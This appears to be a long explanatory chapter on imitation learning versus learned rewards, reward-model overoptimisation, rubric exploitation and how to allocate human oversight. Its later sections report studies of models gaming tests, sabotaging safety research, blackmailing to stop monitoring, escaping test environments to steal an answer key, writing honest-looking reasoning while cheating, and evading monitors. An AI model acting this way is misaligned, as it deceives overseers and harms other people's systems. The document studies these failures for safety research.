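For a robot, learning a reward from demonstrations is most promising when demonstrations are scarce or conditions will change, provided the robot can practise safely. For a language model, the case for learning a reward is clearest when a demonstration shows a good result but leaves out how the expert reached it. If the model can't yet do what the demonstrations show, as with Llama on IFEval, SFT is the better place to start.

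*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tests how the number of demonstrations affects this choice. GPT-5.1 wrote answers suited to adults or children, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Their method, PARED, uses a simple discriminator whose only inputs are eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

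| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

More demonstrations helped SFT much more than they helped PARED alone. The result also depended on whether the features included answer length. Without it, PARED alone reached a win rate of 84.6% with 4,000 demonstrations, better than SFT. With it, the discriminator had to keep learning as the policy changed. When the researchers froze the discriminator after SFT, the policy wrote ever longer answers and the win rate was only 58.1%.

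Part of PARED's success came from the other model's scores. Starting from the original model, rewarding the average of helpfulness and harmlessness, without using the demonstrations, gave 72.4%, about the same as PARED. After SFT, the same simple reward reached only 73.8%, compared with PARED's 85.8%, so the demonstrations helped there. They didn't help with a Gemma model, where the simple reward after SFT scored 75.9% and PARED scored 61.8%.

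Demonstrations can also supplement a checkable reward. Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, another 2026 method, which adds a discriminator to a checking program so that the policy keeps qualities of the demonstrations that the program doesn't measure.

All these methods need more computation than SFT on the same data. One pass of RLSR over 100,000 prompts requires the model to write 800,000 answers, while SFT only processes the 100,000 references. R-AIRL first trains its reward model for 250 steps, then runs 400 rounds, each with one policy update and three reward-model updates. Wang and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation, but they compare methods using the same demonstrations without also equalizing compute. SFT might have narrowed the gap with more compute, since Kopiczko and colleagues more than doubled one model's accuracy by repeating a small dataset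 many times.

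## Whether the learned reward survives being optimised

Frozen reward models led to overoptimisation in Atari, and a frozen discriminator caused a similar problem in the PARED experiments. A reward model can fail in this way even if it is accurate on average, because optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A search that covers more answers is more likely to include the reward model's worst mistakes.

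### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose a language model writes an ordinary answer (true quality 5 out of 10) 89.9% of the time, a good one (8) 10% of the time and a bad one (1) 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores ordinary and good answers correctly but gives bad ones a 10, perhaps because they cite impressive sources that don't exist. It misranks only about one in 500 random pairs of answers, so it would look almost perfect in a test on such pairs. The table shows what happens when the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers.

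| n | Average score | Average true quality |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

A batch of 40 answers almost always includes a good one and has only a 4% chance of including a bad one. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including a bad one, and the reward model picks a bad answer whenever the batch includes one.

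The fall depends on the assumption that the largest overestimates go to bad answers. Errors unrelated to quality need not cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the true quality X and the error Z are independent and follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat{x}]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

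If X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. The best of 1,000 answers then has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3. The score overstates quality, but a longer search never makes the answers worse.

Random errors can still make the true reward fall if they are more extreme for bad answers. In a simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), one candidate in 100 is unsafe but passes a safety filter, and huge overestimates are more common for these candidates than for safe ones. As the number of candidates rises from 1 to 8,192, the average true reward of the chosen answer drops from about 0.79 to 0.20.

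*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, with this kind of selection, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so if it rises and then starts to fall, increasing n further won't raise it again.

Designing the reward more carefully can't remove the risk completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. The practical question is therefore how much a policy can improve before errors in the learned reward start to make it worse.

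### How far a reward model can be pushed

The best-known measurements date from 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests required, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. They then optimised these rewards, starting from SFT policies, and tracked the gold model's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

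$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is gone by d = 5. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

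Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment leaves out mistakes human labellers would make.

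*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula also fit methods that learn directly from preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

The 2022 study found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the improvement Δ from M comparisons and a KL budget of K satisfies

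$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread in true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. At best, the policy picks the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a KL of about 5.3 and a million support about 9.9. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%.

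In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square-root-logarithm formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one. Their theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so it leaves out anything a reward model can infer about answers nobody compared.

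### Choosing among 64 answers

An early OpenAI experiment suggests that it can be better to stay close to the imitation policy. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. They first trained the model by BC on about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons. They optimised the learned reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the other was to sample 64 answers from the unchanged BC policy and pick the one the reward model scored highest.

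People preferred the best of 64 BC answers to a single BC answer 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning policy's answers to BC's only 58% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with selection added little to selection alone. People also preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Selection compares 64 attempts after seeing what each one found, which helps because web searches are unpredictable. Most of the reward model's training data came from BC policies and from selection, so the model may have been more reliable on those answers than on the reinforcement learning policy's. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning and makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves selection less to choose from.

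The scaling laws fit the explanation about training data. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 3.2 for 64 answers. But selection requires generating 64 times as many answers per question. The researchers also warn that BC needs careful tuning for a fair comparison. Adjusting its training length and the randomness of its answers closed much of the gap they had first seen between BC and reinforcement learning.

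### Fresh labels, ensembles and penalties

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting labels on the policy's new answers. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d and the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of βd log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4 points.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model in place of human labellers. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive, even when each new reward model learned only from the latest comparisons. Fresh answers therefore helped without a larger dataset, though pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still. Most of the improvement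 came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Restarting every round from the SFT policy was also safest. A policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied another remedy, scoring each answer with several reward models in the hope that they won't all overrate the same bad one. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the newest one. With larger reward models, averaging and using the lowest score both gave results close to those from pooling all the data.

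The evidence for KL penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported better results with weaker regularisation. In its DPO experiments, β sets how strongly the policy is pulled towards the starting policy, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. The stronger settings may have kept the policy from reaching its peak. A penalty therefore helps only if the developer has some idea of where that peak is.

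### More accurate judges, worse policies

Many newer systems use a language model as the judge. Raychev and colleagues trained such judges for creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter gold model that had learned from Reddit votes on stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but training against the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold model. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

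The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain their different results. Larger judges generally helped, even when larger than the policy. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, had found that reward model size mattered little for summaries.

The policies show signs of having learned to score well with the gold model in particular. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a direct judge began with the same line. A different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and picked those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Raychev and colleagues call that check inconclusive.

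### Written rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria for each prompt, such as "names the main side effect". A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to fit this reward to human comparisons, but it isn't a checkable reward either, because the judge can be wrong.

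In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They then checked the judge's decisions with three frontier models. In the medical runs, early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly accepted, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that did only half of what a criterion required.

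A better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. On 85.8% of prompts, the frontier models using the rubrics preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, since it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. A reward that is easy to learn because it is simple can therefore also be easy to exploit.

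In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random part of each one at every training step. The table shows the peak and late-training average scores that a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model on separate tests.

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
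| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring half the criteria raised the late science score by 7 points. But stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5, higher than any of the late scores. Knowing when to stop is hard because the training judge's score kept rising and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much.

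Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

### Which tasks make a reward exploitable

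A policy can exploit a judge's flaw only if the policy sometimes produces the flawed answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied the rates at which these two things happen to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with model judges, some of which accepted a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. If 1% of the 256 answers in a training step are lone brackets and the judge accepts 60% of them, brackets earn about 1.5 rewards per step. The policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the judge's error rate alone would have predicted the first flaw in only six.

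The policy also exploited the judge more often on hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, it did so on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On a hard problem, a trick that fools the judge is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so training strengthens it more. This fits the Atari results, where frozen rewards did worst in the games that were hardest to explore. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that training can stall around a bad answer even without a top score, as long as it scores above the policy's starting average. On hard tasks, that average is low.

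Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the SFT data, because the original model had used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without the planted examples, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Clean demonstrations can therefore make a flawed judge safer to use, at least for a while.

A policy also finds a reward's flaws more easily when the features they favour are more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and recorded when a policy began to exploit them. On an instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for a bias towards certain words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for a bias towards self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones. The same pattern held across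 the six runs with exploitation, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

Imitation is therefore safer when competent demonstrations exist but the policy rarely succeeds, a good answer is easy to fake, and nobody can keep checking new attempts. Medical advice can easily meet these conditions, since a long answer may satisfy every listed criterion and still contain a dangerous error. Short summaries are less risky because a reader can check them in full. For tasks in between, a developer can keep the imitation policy and use a learned reward only to choose among a few dozen of its answers, as Nakano and colleagues did.

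## Which kind of human oversight to choose

A team training a machine usually has limited human time. People can perform the task, compare the learner's attempts, correct the learner while it works, or mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The team can make most of this choice by answering four questions in order.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can people do the task well? | Collect demonstrations from the most skilled people and clone them | Start from a pretrained model or a stronger model's demonstrations, or split the task into parts people can do |
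| Can people judge attempts better than they can make them? | Spend the next hours on comparisons or success labels | Spend them on more varied demonstrations, or on corrections |
| Can the learner practise safely? | Collect feedback on its own attempts | Use people's judgements to pick which recordings to copy |
| Can people keep judging new attempts during training? | Optimise the learned reward in rounds, with fresh labels each time | Keep the imitation policy and use the reward only to choose among a few dozen of its attempts |

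Demonstrations come first because a learner that starts from nothing may never produce an attempt worth judging. It also makes sense to test the clone before collecting anything else, since the other questions are unnecessary if it already does the job.

A model that only writes text can practise safely, because its developer can throw away bad answers. Practice is no longer safe once the model can send emails or delete files. Similarly, a flying instructor may be better at judging landings than most pilots are at flying them, but a half-trained policy can't practise on a real aircraft. Without a good simulator, the instructor's judgement is most useful for choosing which recorded landings the policy should copy.

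### What an hour of human time buys

The 2020 summarisation study left open whether its labellers' time would have been better spent writing demonstrations. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested this by having the same trained labellers write demonstrations and compare summaries. Some of their 6-billion-parameter models learned to summarise book passages from demonstrations alone, while others learned from demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to about as many comparisons.

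Writing a summary took about three times as long as comparing two. If a comparison takes one unit of time, 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons take 20,000 units. They worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations, which take 30,000. With 10,000 of each, which take 40,000, the learned reward clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations, which take 60,000. Comparisons were therefore a better use of the labellers' time once they had written 5,000 demonstrations. The study didn't try a learned reward with fewer demonstrations, and these figures leave out the computing needed for practice.

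In Atari, by contrast, Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to preferences typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They estimate that preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour. An hour of play contains about 53,000 actions, although most of these are easy to predict from the ones before. Most of the preferences were simulated, so the saving might differ with human judges. Demonstrators also have to know the game, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good result.

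Comparisons provide less information when all the attempts look equally bad. Milani and colleagues report that judges in the 2021 Minecraft contest answered "draw" 80% of the time. In 2022, with better entries and a different pool of judges, draws fell to between 27% and 44%, depending on the task.

Each correction takes more of an operator's time as the learner improves. An operator watching a robot that goes wrong every two minutes can make 30 corrections an hour, but only two if it goes wrong every half hour. Corrections are therefore most useful early in practice. The time needed for each success label stays steadier, because a person can add labels afterwards without watching every attempt.

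### A robot that assembles parts

Suppose a robot has to press a gear onto a shaft. People can do this by remote control, and anyone can see whether the gear is in place. If the parts are cheap and the robot limits its own force, it can also practise safely.

Experienced operators should first record demonstrations from varied starting positions, with small disturbances so that the recordings include recoveries. A policy that uses recent views or executes short sequences of actions can then learn from these recordings. Next, the robot practises. An operator takes over when an insertion goes wrong, and somebody labels the finished parts as successes or failures. Physical Intelligence followed roughly this order with its box-assembling robots, using the success labels in a fixed reward formula.

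Pairwise comparisons would be a poor use of time here because the surgical robot described earlier needed thousands of them for a single task. If inspecting a finished part takes five seconds, one person can label 720 attempts in an hour, which is as many as a robot makes in 24 hours at two minutes per attempt. In the same hour, an operator could record only about 30 demonstrations.

If a sensor can detect that the gear is in place, the reward can be checked automatically and people can spend all their time on corrections. If a failed insertion would ruin an expensive part, practice is no longer safe, so operators should record extra demonstrations of the last few centimetres, where the robot can't undo a mistake.

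### Summaries of short and long documents

People can write a decent summary of a one- or two-page document, and they can compare two summaries even faster. Wu and colleagues' results favour collecting a few thousand demonstrations, then comparisons. The comparisons should include summaries from the latest policy. Stiennon and colleagues mixed these with human reference summaries and summaries from the starting policy and other sources.

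Nobody can reliably compare two summaries of a novel without reading it. Wu and colleagues estimate that having labellers read the whole book would make each label more than 50 times as expensive. Instead, they had a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Labellers wrote or compared summaries of one piece at a time, and judged each summary only against the text the model had received.

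To test the result, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020. With a 175-billion-parameter model, training on the learned reward clearly beat BC. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries, and many read like lists of events.

Some errors came from splitting the books into pieces. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand in a dance, but the model had too little context and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only the same passage could easily approve that summary. Labels from across the whole process worked no better than labels from only the first part of each book. A team should therefore collect most of its labels on the pieces, but pay a few people to read whole documents and check the final summaries.

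### Research that people cannot judge

Suppose a model has to spend weeks investigating an open scientific question. Few people could demonstrate the work, and a reviewer might need months to find a flaw. A learned reward would therefore depend on judgements that nobody trusts, even though reward learning is most tempting when there is little to imitate.

Splitting the task helps if people can do or judge the parts. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model could break a report on climate policy into narrower questions, such as how effective reducing food waste is. Researchers can demonstrate a literature search or compare two analyses of the same data. But if a report has 30 parts and each is correct 95% of the time, all of them are correct only 21% of the time. Some discoveries also depend on connecting parts that look unimportant separately. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question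 which tasks people can split this way.

Another option is to choose research problems with a measurable result. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on one such problem, far more than human researchers did. The agents also found ways to game the task, so a good score is not enough evidence unless somebody checks how they got it.

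Experts' time is probably best spent auditing a few complete reports in depth. If one report in ten contains a serious flaw that a careful audit would find, 20 audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Twenty labels are far too few to train a reward model, but a developer can use them to decide when to stop optimising one. Until audits go well, the developer should rely on imitation for the parts people understand and make little use of a learned reward for the report as a whole.

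### What imitation can pass on

A training method that works well on one task can still make a model behave badly on others. A model trained by imitation copies its demonstrator's faults, and some of these can spread beyond the task it was trained on. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code led it to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

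People can read insecure code and remove it from the training data, but a model's demonstrations may carry traits that no reader would notice. In the 2025 work on subliminal learning, researchers told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Filters removed everything except the numbers and separators, yet a student model fine-tuned only on these sequences sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

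The effect can grow with the amount of data. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained students on unrelated examples from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). Model judges rated 10.7% of a student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. In tests with harmless traits, new examples strengthened the effect even when the total amount of training stayed the same. A small trial dataset can therefore look safe when the full one isn't. The trait can also spread to other kinds of input. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that number sequences moved students' internal representations of images towards the teacher's trait by 5.44% on average, and barely moved them when the teacher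 had no trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

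Dong and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't answer this objection. The original researchers found the effect reliably in GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. For now, a developer who copies a model should test the student at full scale and on subjects outside the training data. Using human demonstrators, or a teacher the developer has examined closely, reduces the risk further.

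### What training for a score can teach

Optimising a reward can produce bad behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models trained on coding tasks with a checkable reward learned to pass the tests without solving the problem. Jose and Stastny recount that the models then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

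Jose and Stastny reproduced this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 coding problems. They made the tests incorrect, so that cheating earned a higher reward than solving the problem honestly, and described the possible cheats in the prompt. Their evaluations included chances for the model to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose in runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the others.

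The UK AI Security Institute also used a checkable reward, with open models, and got less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that most models learned to cheat, but that this led to serious misbehaviour only on some tests. One model with 7 billion parameters framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions in another test.

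A larger experiment at Anthropic suggests why ordinary tests can miss the problem. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model in 80 environments they knew it could exploit, with rewards based on task results. In simulated security tests, the trained model escaped its test environment, stole credentials and launched unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The starting model never launched such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, or no reward for misbehaving.

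OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, measured this attention to graders directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first uses it 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points.

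This gap tended to grow across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The latest version's honesty also depended much more on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty. The gap was 86 points in a separate open model trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original.

None of these experiments used a reward fitted to human preferences. A policy that learns to exploit a reward model might generalise in the same way, but this is untested. Developers may also find cheating harder to notice with a learned reward, because there may be no hidden correct answer to check against.

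### Can this training be made safe?

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models from human preferences, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The concern is that training gives models a reason to seek high scores instead of helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that better graders and fewer exploitable tasks should help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

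Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the book summaries, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he lists worrying behaviour in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, but argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also notes that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, though the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. The disagreement is partly about time. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike stresses that people still have to do the work.

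Inoculation prompting, a promising remedy, involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Teaching the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents, backfired. The model spoke approvingly of cheating but became more misaligned after learning to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it.

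Developers can also use a monitor to detect cheating and penalise it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, then deletes them after training. It also prevented some cheats that the monitor couldn't detect, but the researchers tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

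### Supervising steps or outcomes

Supervision can cover the steps a model takes, as when a monitor reads its work, or only the outcome, as when a test checks its final answer. Judging only the outcome is usually quicker, and it leaves the model free to find a method better than any person's. But it also rewards right answers reached by luck or cheating.

Judging the steps of an attempt can show where it went wrong. For a 20-step solution, a pass-or-fail mark has two possible outcomes, while marking the first wrong step has 21, including the case where no step is wrong. But the labeller has to know what a correct step looks like, which was one of the difficulties DeepSeek had when it tried to reward steps.

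Judging steps separately can also fail to measure how well each step serves the final goal. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary on its own and passed no reward from the final summary back to earlier ones. A summary of chapter two could therefore receive the full reward even if it left out a detail that explains the ending.

Written reasoning is a particularly unreliable kind of step, because a model can write one thing and do another. When Golechha and colleagues added a KL penalty, they more often saw the model cheat on the tests while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A supervisor who rewarded good reasoning might have reinforced the pretence. Records of what the model did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran, are harder to fake.

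Judging the outcome is enough for the gear and the short summary, because people can inspect the whole result. For the research task, people need to supervise both its parts and the model's actions. The task also needs some expert audits whose verdicts are never used in the reward, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to fool the auditors.
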